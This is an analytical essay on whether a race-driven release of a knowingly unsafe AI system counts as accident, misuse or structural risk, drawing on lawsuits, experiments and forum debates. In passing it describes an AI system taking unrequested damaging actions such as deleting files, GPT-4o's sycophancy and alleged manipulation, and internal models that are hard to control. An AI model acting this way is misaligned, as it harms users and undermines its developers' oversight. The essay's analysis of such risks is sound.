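# Accident, misuse or structural risk: how to classify the release of AI known to be unsafe under competitive pressure

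## The three categories and the case that strains them

Writers on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) commonly sort them into three groups: accidents, in which a system goes wrong; misuse, in which a person uses a system to cause harm; and structural risks, which arise from competition and other pressures on the people who build and use the technology. Regulators, company boards and accident investigators can use these categories to decide where to look for a remedy. The categories work well enough for a self-driving car that misreads a junction or a criminal who automates fraud, but they are harder to apply when a developer under competitive pressure releases a system it knows is unsafe.

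Firm A's tests show that its new AI system sometimes takes damaging actions that nobody asked for, and the firm has no reliable way to stop it. A wants nobody hurt and would like several more months to fix the system. But Firm B is weeks from releasing something similar, and A's managers believe that if they delay, they will lose customers and investors they could not win back, so they release the system.

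In a race-driven unsafe release, a developer believes its system poses a serious danger but releases it anyway because rivals are close. The case combines four elements, any of which could be absent while the others remain. First, the developer knows of the danger. Without that knowledge, it would be an ordinary manufacturer whose product turned out to be faulty. Second, it has no wish to harm, unlike an attacker. Third, it is under pressure from rivals. Without that pressure, it would be a firm that gambled for its own convenience. Fourth, the system itself may misbehave. If it worked exactly as designed, the danger would have to come from somewhere else, such as what its users did with it.

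Experts rate a very similar risk among the most serious from AI. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), 272 experts rated 24 AI risks over several rounds of anonymous consultation. One was "competitive dynamics", a race among developers or states that raises the chance they "release unsafe and error-prone systems". The experts put its expected severity at 3.49 on a five-point scale, tied with dangerous AI capabilities for the highest rating. They also estimated a 16.6% chance that the race would cause catastrophic harm (for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses) within five years if companies and governments carried on as before. These figures are averages of expert opinion, and nobody can yet check them against a record of events. The item also covers more than firm A's case, since a developer in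 a hurry may release an unsafe system without knowing it.

States could face the same choice. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) raises the possibility that officials would tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if they considered falling behind a rival unacceptable.

### What the third category was for

The three categories come from *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019), a short article for the law and security site Lawfare. At the time, most people in the field used only two, misuse and accident. The article defines misuse risk as the possibility that people use AI "in an unethical manner". The clearest cases involve malice, such as faking a video for political disruption or turning a drone into a mobile bomb. Accident risk involves harm from AI systems "behaving in unintended ways", as when a self-driving car misunderstands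 its environment and crashes.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe accepted both categories but argued that they left out a great deal, above all the ways technology creates danger by changing people's incentives and surroundings. They called this third kind of risk structural, after social scientists' distinction between "structure" (the situation people are in) and "agency" (what a particular person chooses to do). A risk is structural when changing one actor's behaviour would leave the level of danger roughly the same.

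Two earlier papers show how a case like firm A's could fall between the older categories of accident and misuse. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) sets out a research programme on accidents, defined as unintended and harmful behaviour that may emerge from poor design, such as when designers give a system the wrong objective or train it on poor data. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) covers misuse, limited to people and organisations that deploy AI, or compromise an AI system, to undermine someone else's security. It expressly excludes a "race to the bottom" on safety between competitors who bear no malice, though it calls such threats "real, important, and urgent". Dafoe co-wrote the 2018 paper, and the 2019 article seems in part an attempt to classify what that paper left out.

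### Beyond the last step

Zwetsloot and Dafoe's main argument is that harms usually result from long causal chains, while discussions of accidents and misuse tend to focus on the last step, the system that misbehaved or the person who misused it. Policy then focuses on that step too, through ethical guidelines for engineers and users, bans on obviously dangerous technology, and punishment for whoever was to blame.

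Zwetsloot and Dafoe illustrate what this misses with the outbreak of the First World War. European armies in 1914 relied on railways with interlocking timetables, so a government had to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. On one prominent reading of the war's origins, this helped turn uncertainty and largely defensive decisions into a general conflict. Historians still argue about how much the railways mattered, as they acknowledge, but the example only has to be possible to support their point. The trains ran as their builders intended and nobody misused them, so an analyst limited to accident and misuse could not have classified the railways' role.

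Accident investigators had reached a similar view some years earlier. After the space shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003, the board that investigated the loss complained, in a statement that Spaceflight Now published, that inquiries too often blame a failure "only on the last step in a complex process". The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) says that when investigators stop at the technical flaw and the individual mistake, the people in charge usually "fix the technical problem and replace or retrain the individual responsible", and then believe the problem solved. The board itself looked much further back, to a shuttle programme that had lost 40% of its purchasing power in a decade while keeping up its launch schedule. No rival was behind this pressure, and the board traced part of NASA's trouble to the end of the space race with the Soviet Union, because that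 rivalry had made large budgets easy to justify. Competition is thus one source of structural pressure among several, and removing it does not guarantee safety.

We can apply the same method to firm A by working backwards from an injury. The causes, from latest to earliest, are the system's damaging action, the decision to release it, the test results the managers had, B's launch date, and the investors and customers who reward whichever firm launches first. An inquiry could stop at any of these points and correctly identify a cause.

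It matters where the explanation of a harm stops, because each label implies a different view of what would have prevented the harm. According to Zwetsloot and Dafoe, calling a harm misuse assumes that different motives or incentives, or less access to the technology, would have prevented it. Calling it an accident assumes that a more patient, competent or cautious engineer would have prevented it. Both assumptions concern a single agent, whereas a structural explanation concerns the situation. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare this to explaining an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask what made the slope so steep than which event set the snow moving.

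Clarke and Whittlestone explain in *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* why that can be the better question. Many different people might set off the avalanche, and a safety effort aimed at individuals would have to stop every one of them. In firm A's case, B corresponds to the next walker on the slope. The comparison is weaker in one respect, because a walker may not know that the snow is unstable, whereas A had tested its system.

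Later work has continued to link labels to remedies, as the original article did. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind research plan that Dafoe co-wrote, groups risks by which countermeasures would suit them. It divides accidents into misalignment, where a system knowingly acts against its developer's intent, and honest mistakes, but keeps misuse and structural risk as categories. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) sorts the dangers of AI agents in much the same way.

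### Two directions of influence

According to Zwetsloot and Dafoe, structural causes run in two directions. AI can change the situation in which people act, and the situation can change what people do with AI.

Their main example of AI changing the situation is nuclear deterrence. A nuclear state feels secure if it could strike back after an attack. If AI made it much easier to track missiles and submarines, a state might begin to doubt that its weapons would survive, and in a crisis even a defensively minded government would feel pressure to escalate first. AI would have made the resulting war more likely even if no AI system were used in the fighting.

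Firm A's case runs in the other direction, because the existing market and B's closeness influence a decision about an AI system. Zwetsloot and Dafoe illustrate this with a fatal crash in 2018, in which Uber engineers under career and market pressure had switched off a self-driving car's emergency brake. They also cite Bob Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, who thought the United States would pursue autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did so first and their machine speed put it at a disadvantage. Work reasoned as firm A does, while well aware that such systems can fail. Dafoe later confirmed this classification in *AI Governance* (2022), a chapter of *The Oxford Handbook of AI Governance*, which describes a high-stakes race that pushes the parties to cut corners on safety and calls it a "structural risk". The two directions can also reinforce each other, since A's release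 becomes part of the situation in which B must decide.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) describes a game used to test how strongly such pressures affect real decisions. The 338 participants played in pairs and chose between Safe and Unsafe development in each round. A Safe choice moved a player forward one step. An Unsafe choice moved the player one and a half steps and paid more immediately, but it raised that player's chance of a setback if they won or tied the race. The maximum chance was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Each game lasted at least five rounds, and each round after that had a one in five chance of being the last, so players didn't know exactly when the race would end.

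The researchers' preregistered predictions failed. Players facing a 90% maximum risk were no safer than players facing 60%, and people's general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. In exploratory analysis, the most robust pattern was that players chose Unsafe more often after their opponent had done so. The evidence is weaker for the effect of position, which gives the paper its title. When both players had just chosen Safe, players who were further ahead were less likely to choose Unsafe, but this was statistically significant only in the analysis that controlled for each player's opening move (p = 0.048, against 0.113 without it).

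The experiment therefore gives moderate support to the idea that people take risks in response to a rival's risk-taking, and weaker support to the idea that they do so out of fear of falling behind. The players also risked only their own winnings, so the experiment leaves out a central feature of firm A's case, which is that much of the harm from a dangerous AI system would fall on people outside the race.

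### Why each label half fits

Firm A's case fits one definition of "accident" but only part of another. The firm did not want its system to take damaging actions, so if the system takes them, it is behaving in unintended ways, which is enough to meet Zwetsloot and Dafoe's definition. But Amodei and colleagues also describe an accident as a case where a system produces "harmful and unexpected results", and A's results are harmful but not unexpected. Work on accidents consists largely of helping engineers foresee failures and build sturdier systems. A's engineers did foresee this failure, but they lacked the time to address it, or the authority to insist on having that time.

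Because A knowingly exposed strangers to danger, its release could count as misuse under Zwetsloot and Dafoe's definition, which is based on unethical use and mentions malice only as the clearest case. Other definitions exclude A. Brundage and colleagues require an aim to undermine someone's security, which A lacks. Shah and colleagues define misuse as a user causing harm against the developer's intent, but A is the developer. It is also odd to say that A misused a product when it only put the product on sale.

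The case for classifying the release as structural is that, if A had waited, B might have exposed the public to much the same danger a few weeks later. Whether B would have done so depends on how similar its system is, whether its own tests show the same fault, and whether it would have held back had A done so. Pressure from a rival also injures nobody by itself, since something still has to go wrong in the system and someone still has to approve the release. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of routes to catastrophe, notes that competition often works through other mechanisms "rather than as a separate initiating event".

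One response is to allow a case more than one label. Clarke and Whittlestone regard structure as a perspective that can be taken on any risk, including accidents and misuse. They report that they had been getting confused about the boundaries of "structural risk" as a category, and that developers' incentives to skimp on safety were one of the confusing cases. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) instead gives the AI race a category of its own.

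A regulator or board reviewing firm A's release still has to decide who should act, and the answer depends on the category. If the release was an accident, engineers should improve the tests and repair the system. If it was misuse, those with the power to restrain or punish A, such as a court or A's own directors, should act. If it was structural, no single firm can fix the problem, so governments should act, or the competing firms should act together.

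Each category causes a problem if used alone. Classifying the release purely as an accident would send the engineers to look for a fault they have already found. If it is classified purely as misuse, A may get new managers just as B launches. A purely structural account would give A's present managers an excuse, since they could say that anyone in their position would have done the same.

Across the risks in the study, the expert panel that Saeri and colleagues consulted assigned most of the responsibility for acting to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies, although it judged users and the general public the most exposed to harm. The panel also seems to have thought that the race could be influenced. When the experts imagined that pragmatic safeguards were in place, they no longer gave competitive dynamics more than a 10% chance of causing catastrophe,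 though they still put dangerous capabilities above that level.

How far governments can act on a structural diagnosis depends partly on whether the rivals are in the same country. Within one country, as Zwetsloot and Dafoe note, legislatures, agencies and courts can set rules and liabilities that bind every competitor, provided the regulators have the money and skill to do it. No authority can bind competitors in different countries in this way, so if B is based abroad, A's government can order A to wait but has to negotiate with B's government to get B to wait too.

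## Establishing what the developer knew and why it released

To classify firm A's release, an investigator has to establish what the people behind it knew about the danger at the time and why they went ahead. The example states both. In a real case, the investigator has to piece them together from test reports, emails and testimony, usually after someone has been harmed and the firm has hired lawyers.

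### The ladder of mental states

Criminal lawyers grade a wrong partly by what the wrongdoer had in mind, and a commenter on Clarke and Whittlestone's article suggested using the same grades for AI. The highest is intent, which the commenter equated roughly with misuse. Next come oblique intent, where the person knows that harm will be a side effect; recklessness, where the person knows there is a chance of harm; and negligence, where the person should have known. The commenter called the lowest grade "accident", meaning that nobody could have expected the person to know. "Blameless ignorance" is a safer name for it, because people dispute what "accident" covers. Misuse and accident are therefore only the highest and lowest grades, and firm A falls somewhere between them.

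Many American states have drawn on the four grades of fault in the Model Penal Code, a template for criminal law that the American Law Institute published in 1962: purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence. "Knowledge" of a result means being practically certain that it will follow, so it covers oblique intent. A reckless person "consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk", and doing so must be "a gross deviation" from how a law-abiding person would behave in that situation. A negligent person runs the same kind of risk without being aware of it, but should have been aware. Civil courts, which hear most claims over faulty products, generally require only ordinary carelessness for negligence.

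Changing one fact at a time moves firm A up or down the ladder.

| Rung | State of mind | Firm A would be here if |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Wants the harm | its managers hoped the system would damage the networks of B's customers |
| Oblique intent | Is practically certain of the harm | its tests had shown the damaging action in almost every long session |
| Recklessness | Knows of a substantial and unjustifiable risk and takes it | the facts stay as first described: occasional damaging actions and no reliable way to stop them |
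| Negligence | Should have known of the risk | it had skipped a test that any careful developer would run |
| Blameless ignorance | Could not reasonably have known | it had run every test then available, and the fault first appeared in use |

Oblique intent is hard to distinguish from recklessness when a product has millions of users. Suppose each session with A's system carries a one-in-a-million chance of serious injury, and customers run ten million sessions in the first week. If the sessions are independent, the chance that nobody gets hurt is (1 − 0.000001)^10,000,000, or about 1 in 22,000. A's managers would then be practically certain of injuring someone, even though the risk to each user is very small. Car makers also know that some people will die in crashes involving their cars, but few people would say that they intend those deaths. An investigator should therefore specify the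 harm (an injury to somebody, an injury to a particular user, a catastrophe) before deciding which mental state applies. For mass-market products, whether the risk was justifiable usually matters more than whether some harm was certain.

A's reason for releasing its system helps determine whether A was reckless, because under the Model Penal Code, whether a risk was justifiable depends partly on the nature and purpose of what the person was doing. Keeping investors happy is a poor reason to expose strangers to danger. A's managers would have a better reason if they had good evidence that B's system was much more dangerous and that releasing their own would keep B's off the market.

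### Evidence of knowledge and of motive

The best evidence of knowledge is a dated test report, with proof that someone with the power to stop the release had read it. Warnings from staff come next, especially specific ones. A manager learns far more from an engineer's warning that the system deleted files without permission in 4 of 200 trials than from a colleague's message about feeling uneasy. The sign-off record also helps because it shows who approved the release, and it may show that the safety team asked for a delay and who overruled the request.

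Shortened testing is harder to interpret. A firm that cuts a two-month test to a week learns less about its system, which on its own suggests negligence. If managers cut the test because they feared what it would find, they were closer to recklessness or worse. The Model Penal Code addresses this kind of avoidance by treating someone who is aware of a high probability that a fact exists as knowing it, unless they actually believe it does not. An investigator should therefore ask who shortened the test, what the early results looked like, and whether anyone proposed finishing it after launch.

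To show that rivalry was the motive, an investigator would look for a launch date that was moved earlier soon after a competitor's announcement, messages that mention the competitor, and board papers that estimate what the firm would lose by waiting. Firms constantly discuss their competitors, so a message proves little unless it connects the competitor to the decision to skip or ignore a safety step. Firms also hurry for other reasons, such as a funding round or a conference. The strongest evidence would be a manager's written statement that the system was not ready and that the competitor's launch left no time to fix it, but few managers would write that down.

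### GPT-4o: the launch and the lawsuits

Outsiders can usually see little of what a developer knew or why it released a model, as the history of GPT-4o, OpenAI's model for its chatbot ChatGPT, shows. OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024 and then updated it several times. The allegations of a rushed release are about the original launch, but the mistake OpenAI admitted was in an April 2025 update.

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in August 2025. Their 16-year-old son Adam had died by suicide that April after months of conversations with ChatGPT. In *Raine v. OpenAI, Complaint* (2025), they allege that OpenAI launched GPT-4o while "facing competition from Google and others", with features meant to make users emotionally dependent, and that its executives knew these features would endanger minors. They accuse Altman of knowingly speeding up the launch and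 bypassing safety protocols, unnamed employees of compressing the safety tests and overriding recommendations to delay, and unnamed investors of pressing for speed to meet "financial and/or competitive objectives". *ChatGPT Parent Company Allegedly Dismantled Safety Protocols Before Teen's Death*, an article in Daily Citizen, an advocacy group's news site, reports the more specific claim that OpenAI rushed the tests to release GPT-4o before Google's Gemini.

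These are still allegations, but if the Raines can prove them all, they will have nearly everything on an investigator's list. They claim personal knowledge only of their own acts and experiences. They make every other claim "upon information and belief", the legal phrase for things a person believes but did not witness. They could not yet name the employees or investors involved, and they join the employees' alleged misdeeds with "and/or", which leaves open who did what. Even if everything they allege is true, their account differs from firm A's case in one respect, because they say ChatGPT worked "exactly as designed", whereas A's system does things that nobody asked for.

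Fortune (2025) reported in November on seven more suits alleging that OpenAI knowingly released GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic (too ready to flatter and agree) and psychologically manipulative. Such warnings would be strong evidence of recklessness if they were put in writing before May 2024 and addressed to the people who approved the launch.

In October 2025 the Raines changed their claim from "reckless indifference to intentional misconduct", according to *News Alert* (2025), a one-page summary of their amended complaint. The new claim rests on the allegation that OpenAI twice removed suicide-prevention safeguards before Adam's death to increase user engagement. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Relaxed Self-Harm Safeguards Before Suicide, Suit Says* (2025) reports that the family says one weakening of the safeguards came two months before the death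 and cites a revision of the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave. Ostrovsky (2025) noted that the new theory could raise the damages.

"Intentional" seems to describe the change to the safeguards more than the death. TIME reported that the family's lawyers will have to prove that OpenAI was aware of the risks and disregarded them, which is close to the Model Penal Code's definition of recklessness. A firm can relax a rule or move a date on purpose while only risking the harm that follows. The state of mind that matters for classifying a release is the one about the harm. Also, the motive alleged here is engagement, which a firm might pursue even without a rival.

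### The April 2025 update

OpenAI gave its own account of the later release in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company says that an update to GPT-4o, which it finished rolling out on 25 April 2025, made the model noticeably more eager to please. The model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions, and OpenAI acknowledged that such behaviour could raise concerns about mental health.

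The fault came from several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. OpenAI trains a model partly by scoring its answers and making high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people sometimes prefer an agreeable answer. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the influence of the main score, which had been limiting sycophancy.

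Before the launch, the automated evaluations generally looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers, who judged the model's behaviour by talking to it, said that it "felt" slightly off. None explicitly reported sycophancy, and some were more worried about a change in tone and style. OpenAI's launch process had no test for sycophancy, although its staff had discussed the risk "for a while" and its Model Spec discouraged the behaviour. The company had to decide whether to hold back the update because of the testers' impressions alone. It launched the update, citing the positive response from users, and later wrote that "this was the wrong call". The problem was clear by Sunday 27 April, and OpenAI began restoring the previous version the next day.

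In its account, OpenAI concedes that it had some warning and no test for a kind of fault it already knew about, which fits negligence fairly well. Recklessness would require someone to have recognised a substantial risk to users and accepted it, and the account contains no such admission. However, OpenAI had an obvious interest in describing the episode as an oversight, and internal messages could show otherwise. The company does not mention rivals as a reason for launching, so the update is weak evidence of a race.

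The admission cannot settle the Raines' case either, because Adam Raine died on 11 April 2025, two weeks before OpenAI released the update. The remark about earlier discussions of sycophancy may be more useful to the family's lawyers, but OpenAI does not say when those discussions began or who took part.

### Where the litigation stands

The court orders so far concern procedure and do not decide what OpenAI knew. In February 2026 the Superior Court of California, in *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), joined the Raines' suit with eleven others and paused them all until a trial judge took over. OpenAI supported joining the suits, and the Raines objected. The Daily Journal (2026) reported that in April a federal judge declined to halt a separate suit over a death linked to ChatGPT.

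By 1 December 2026 the coordinated group had reached 33 suits, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). Swift (2026), in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, had reported in July that the litigation could last for years. In October eight state attorneys general also filed suits, mainly over OpenAI's claims about safety. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, summarise one of the states' arguments, which is that whistleblowers and internal watchdogs have indicated that the company "should be aware" of the dangers, yet it has hurried from one release to the next with too little testing. "Should be aware" describes negligence, a lower level of fault than the Raines now claim.

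Even if the families win, the verdict may not establish what Altman or anyone else at OpenAI knew. The coordinated suits rely heavily on strict product liability, under which a company can be liable for a defective product regardless of what anyone there knew. OpenAI argues that this rule does not apply because ChatGPT is a service, and *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) notes that courts have typically seen software that way. A settlement could also end the cases before internal documents become public. A regulator that needs to establish what OpenAI knew will probably have to use its own powers to demand documents.

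### Judging the warning without the outcome

Anyone who examines a release after the harm already knows which warning turned out to be right. After OpenAI's sycophancy update, Simon Willison (2025) thought the company's biggest mistake was letting automated evaluations and user trials override the testers' judgment. A writer at Interconnects, a newsletter about AI, was more sympathetic, arguing that models often seem weird during development, that it can be very hard to say what is wrong with them, and that a company may have hundreds of signals to check before a release.

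The testers' unease is weaker evidence if they often felt the same way about updates that turned out fine. Suppose that 5% of updates have a serious fault, and that testers sense something odd in 90% of the faulty updates and 30% of the sound ones. An update that seems odd to them then has only about a 14% chance of being faulty. With these invented numbers, a manager who launched despite the unease would usually have been right that the update was sound. Launching was perhaps still the wrong decision, because a 14% chance of a serious fault may well justify another week of testing when the delay would do little harm.

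Investigators can reduce hindsight bias by reconstructing the evidence the firm had just before the release, including the reassuring results, and showing it to experts who do not know what happened next. They can also count the similar warnings the firm had received earlier and check what happened after each one. Firms can help by recording predictions before each launch, though a manager who expects a lawsuit may prefer not to.

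### When staff know and executives do not

So far "firm A knew" has been shorthand for a group of people who may have known different things. Perhaps an engineer saw the damaging actions, a team leader summarised them as "minor issues", and the executive who approved the release read only the summary. English criminal courts traditionally looked for a senior person who could count as the company's "directing mind", so a fact known only to engineers did not count as the company's knowledge. American federal courts more readily attribute to a company what its employees learn at work, and some have added together pieces of knowledge that different employees held. Under the English approach, a firm can benefit from keeping bad news away from senior staff, while the American approach could treat a whole firm as knowing something because of one junior employee's unread note.

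An article from November 2026 suggests that this gap is a current problem at the leading developers. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), Axios drew on more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said many employees no longer believed that the most powerful internal models could be released safely to the public, because the models had become difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Employees with direct knowledge feared that executives would choose profits over safety, and several felt that executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were.

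The sources are anonymous, and unlike firm A, neither company has yet released the models they describe. In response, an OpenAI spokesperson pointed to new safety requirements that could slow the company's releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that the company might hold back "even when it costs us" and mentioned that it had delayed the early training of a recent model for security reasons.

If either company released such a model and it caused harm, its leaders would find it hard to claim they were unaware of the general danger. Altman has publicly praised a proposal for industry-wide limits on AI development, and Anthropic's alignment lead, quoting an essay by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in September that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe". But being worried about AI in general is different from knowing that a particular model failed a test, so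 an investigator would still have to find out whether that model's results reached the people who approved its release.

A developer's leaders may also receive a warning and reject it. OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026) describes suits by victims of a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, who allege that officials responsible for OpenAI's public relations overrode its safety team's recommendation to refer the shooter's account to the authorities. OpenAI disputes this. The decision concerned one user's account rather than the release of a model, but an investigator of either would need to know who made the recommendation, who rejected it, and what reasons they gave.

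It is therefore better to place each person on the ladder separately, and then ask how information travelled between them. An executive who never heard of a fault because a subordinate hid it may be blameless, but one who let the reporting system decay was probably negligent. An executive who told staff to keep bad results out of writing belongs with those who knew, because ignorance is no defence in that case.

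### Honest disagreement about the odds

People can also draw different conclusions from the same test results. Some of the insiders who spoke to Axios thought the problem of controlling advanced models was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. At firm A, an engineer might put the chance of a serious incident in the first year at 10% and a manager at 0.1%. If the manager sincerely believes that estimate and considers 0.1% trivial, the release would not be reckless under the Model Penal Code even if the engineer was right, because recklessness requires awareness of a substantial risk. The manager could still be negligent if a reasonable person would have seen that the estimate was too low.

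This gives managers a reason to believe, or to say they believe, whatever suits the launch date. One check is when the estimate changed. If A's managers put the risk at 5% in March and at 0.5% in April, and the only news in between was B's launch date, the new figure probably reflects the race. The managers' precautions are also evidence. If they call a system safe for the public but keep it off the company's own network, they presumably have doubts about its safety.

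The investigator often does not need to decide whose estimate was right. Whether a risk is "substantial" depends on how bad the harm would be as well as how likely it is, and a 0.1% chance of killing 10,000 people amounts to ten expected deaths. If the release was unjustifiable even on the lowest figure the managers accepted, they were reckless, and the rung is the same whether or not the engineer's 10% was right.

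## Deciding whether it was an accident

An investigator who concludes that firm A was reckless still has to decide whether to call the resulting harm an accident. People who agree on every fact of such a case answer differently, partly because they use "accident" in different senses and partly because they disagree about how the word affects listeners.

### Krueger's objection

The machine-learning researcher David Krueger argues that the word "accident" lets developers off too easily. He made the argument in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (2023), a post on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers debate. ("X-risk" is short for existential risk, which includes human extinction.) Krueger expects companies to deploy AI negligently or recklessly and to ignore the harm to others unless somebody regulates them. In his view, calling the result an accident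 makes it sound unpredictable, when those responsible "should have known better" and some almost certainly did. A later comment in the same discussion also rejects the word "accident" for a "known side-effect."

Krueger thinks "misuse" is wrong too, because it suggests villains who got exactly what they wanted. Almost nobody wants to destroy the world, but many people would accept some risk of it for a large personal benefit, and Firm A's managers fit that description well. Krueger later explained that the objection was to pairing "accident" with "misuse", more than to either word alone.

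### In defence of the word

Rohin Shah, lead author of the Google DeepMind research plan, replied that when a company releases a product, the word "accident" tends to invite blame, because people ask why the company didn't deal with the problem. Shah's example was the Boeing 737 MAX. Two of these airliners crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019, killing 346 people, after flight-control software repeatedly pushed the nose down. People call those crashes accidents and blame Boeing for them. Shah thought "structural" sounds much more like a claim that no particular person or organisation was in the wrong.

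The Boeing example resembles firm A's case. A committee of the US House of Representatives concluded in 2020 that pressure to compete with a new Airbus had led Boeing to cut costs and protect its schedule in ways that endangered the public. Krueger called Shah's reply "a good point" but still worried that "accident" makes people think developers just need to be more careful, when their incentives push them to be less careful.

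Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of artificial general intelligence (AI with roughly human-level abilities across the board), did not see why calling something an accident should excuse anyone. Someone who drives with their eyes closed for 20 seconds on a dare and crashes into a shop has had an accident and is plainly to blame. President Carter's commission on the partial meltdown of a nuclear reactor in 1979 called it the "Accident at Three Mile Island" and still assigned plenty of blame.

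Byrnes also needs a word for catastrophes that the people who switched on an AGI did not want. Newcomers often assume that warnings about AI are about someone using it to kill on purpose, because the alternative sounds like science fiction. Byrnes finds that they still assume this after many corrections.

Rob Bensinger, another commenter, also defined an accident as an outcome the developers did not intend. On this view, a would-be dictator whose AI escapes control has caused an accident, because what the dictator wanted to do with it no longer matters. Bensinger opposed a proposal to say "recklessness" instead, because researchers might examine their own feelings, find nothing reckless, and conclude that the risk was low, when they should have been examining the AI. But Bensinger also objected that "accident" sounds minor, like breaking a plate.

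Safety engineers have long used "accident" without implying surprise. Erich Grunewald pointed out in the same discussion that people in aviation call crashes accidents, although they know that crashes sometimes happen and usually take the danger very seriously. Grunewald recalled that Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, defines an accident as roughly an "unplanned and undesired loss". Leveson's 1995 textbook *Safeware* adds that the event need not be unexpected. This usage helps investigators, who would otherwise have to establish who had foreseen a loss before they could decide whether the case was theirs.

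### Wanted and foreseen

Byrnes and Bensinger use "accident" to mean that nobody wanted the harm. Krueger takes the word to imply that nobody foresaw the harm or should have foreseen it. Applying both senses to four releases shows where they differ.

| Release | Did the developer want the harm? | Did it foresee the harm? | Accident for Byrnes and Bensinger? | Accident for Krueger? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
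| A firm builds its system to damage a rival's customers | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Firm A releases a system despite a fault its tests found | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| A firm skips a basic test that would have found the fault | No | No, but it should have | Yes | No |
| A firm runs every available test and the fault first appears in use | No | No | Yes | Yes |

The two sides disagree only about the middle rows, and even there they could accept the same description of what happened. In the discussion, Seb Farquhar similarly suggested placing negligent but unintended events between "accident" and "misuse".

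Even after this separation, Krueger and Byrnes still disagree about how most people understand the word "accident", and both relied on their own experience of how people talk. Another commenter, Olivier Coutu, noted that road-safety specialists are moving away from the word because it sounds like an attempt to escape blame, as when a child who has broken a vase says it was an accident. Byrnes answered that a parent who replies "you should have been more careful" has accepted that it was an accident and blamed the child anyway. A survey could settle what listeners infer, but nobody in the discussion produced one, and Byrnes acknowledged that the answer might vary by region or profession.

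It is also unclear what counts as wanting a harm. Krueger asked Bensinger whether developers "intend" an outcome only if they seek it, or also if they know it will follow. Krueger's usage seems better when the harm is practically certain. A factory owner who pipes poison into a river to save money may regret killing the fish, but few people would call their deaths an accident.

The deepest disagreement is about causes. Byrnes asked whether Krueger would still object if a browser extension replaced every "accident" with a phrase meaning that the people who ran the AGI code had not wanted the incident. Krueger would, partly because the phrase assumes there is such a thing as "the AGI code", which leaves out many ways a catastrophe could happen. But Byrnes agreed that existential risk doesn't divide well into accident and misuse. If two countries fought a war with AGI on both sides, the crossfire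 could kill everyone even if each system did what its designers wanted and neither country misused it.

### The crash in Tempe

Writers on AI risk have argued over whether to call one real death an "accident". On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car operated by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Clarke and Whittlestone mistakenly refer to "the passenger's death". Herzberg was a pedestrian, and Uber had stopped carrying passengers in its test cars the previous November.

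Clarke and Whittlestone wrote that the case had structural causes but could also be "well-described" as an accident risk. A commenter objected that engineers who disabled an emergency brake must have realised they were making the car less safe. Someone replying on the article's behalf said that "can partly be described as an accident" would have been better wording.

The US National Transportation Safety Board's final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), is the fullest account of the crash. The car was travelling at 44 mph when its radar first detected Herzberg, 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, then as a bicycle, and switched between labels several times. Each time the label changed, the software discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it could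 not determine that she was crossing the road. It detected that a collision was imminent only 1.2 seconds before impact.

The software was designed not to brake for the next second. It then sounded an alarm and began a plan to slow the car gradually. The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, had been streaming a television show on a phone and looked up about a second before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash.

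References to "the emergency brake" conflate two decisions by Uber. The first was to make Uber's own software wait one second when avoiding a collision required very hard braking, so that the software could check for a false alarm or the operator could take over. After that second, the software would brake hard only if doing so could still prevent the crash, not just to make it less severe. The second decision was to switch off Volvo's built-in collision warning and automatic braking whenever Uber's software was driving.

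Switching off Volvo's system probably mattered more than the one-second wait in Uber's software. In simulations run by Volvo, its system avoided Herzberg in 17 of 20 variations of her movement and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in that result and assumed that the sensors worked ideally, but a track test by Thatcham Research, a British organisation, supported it. By the time Uber's software detected the danger, avoiding Herzberg would have required harder braking than its design allowed. Because the software never braked hard for a crash it could not prevent, removing the wait alone would only have started the alarm and the gradual slowing a second earlier.

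### What Uber had reason to expect

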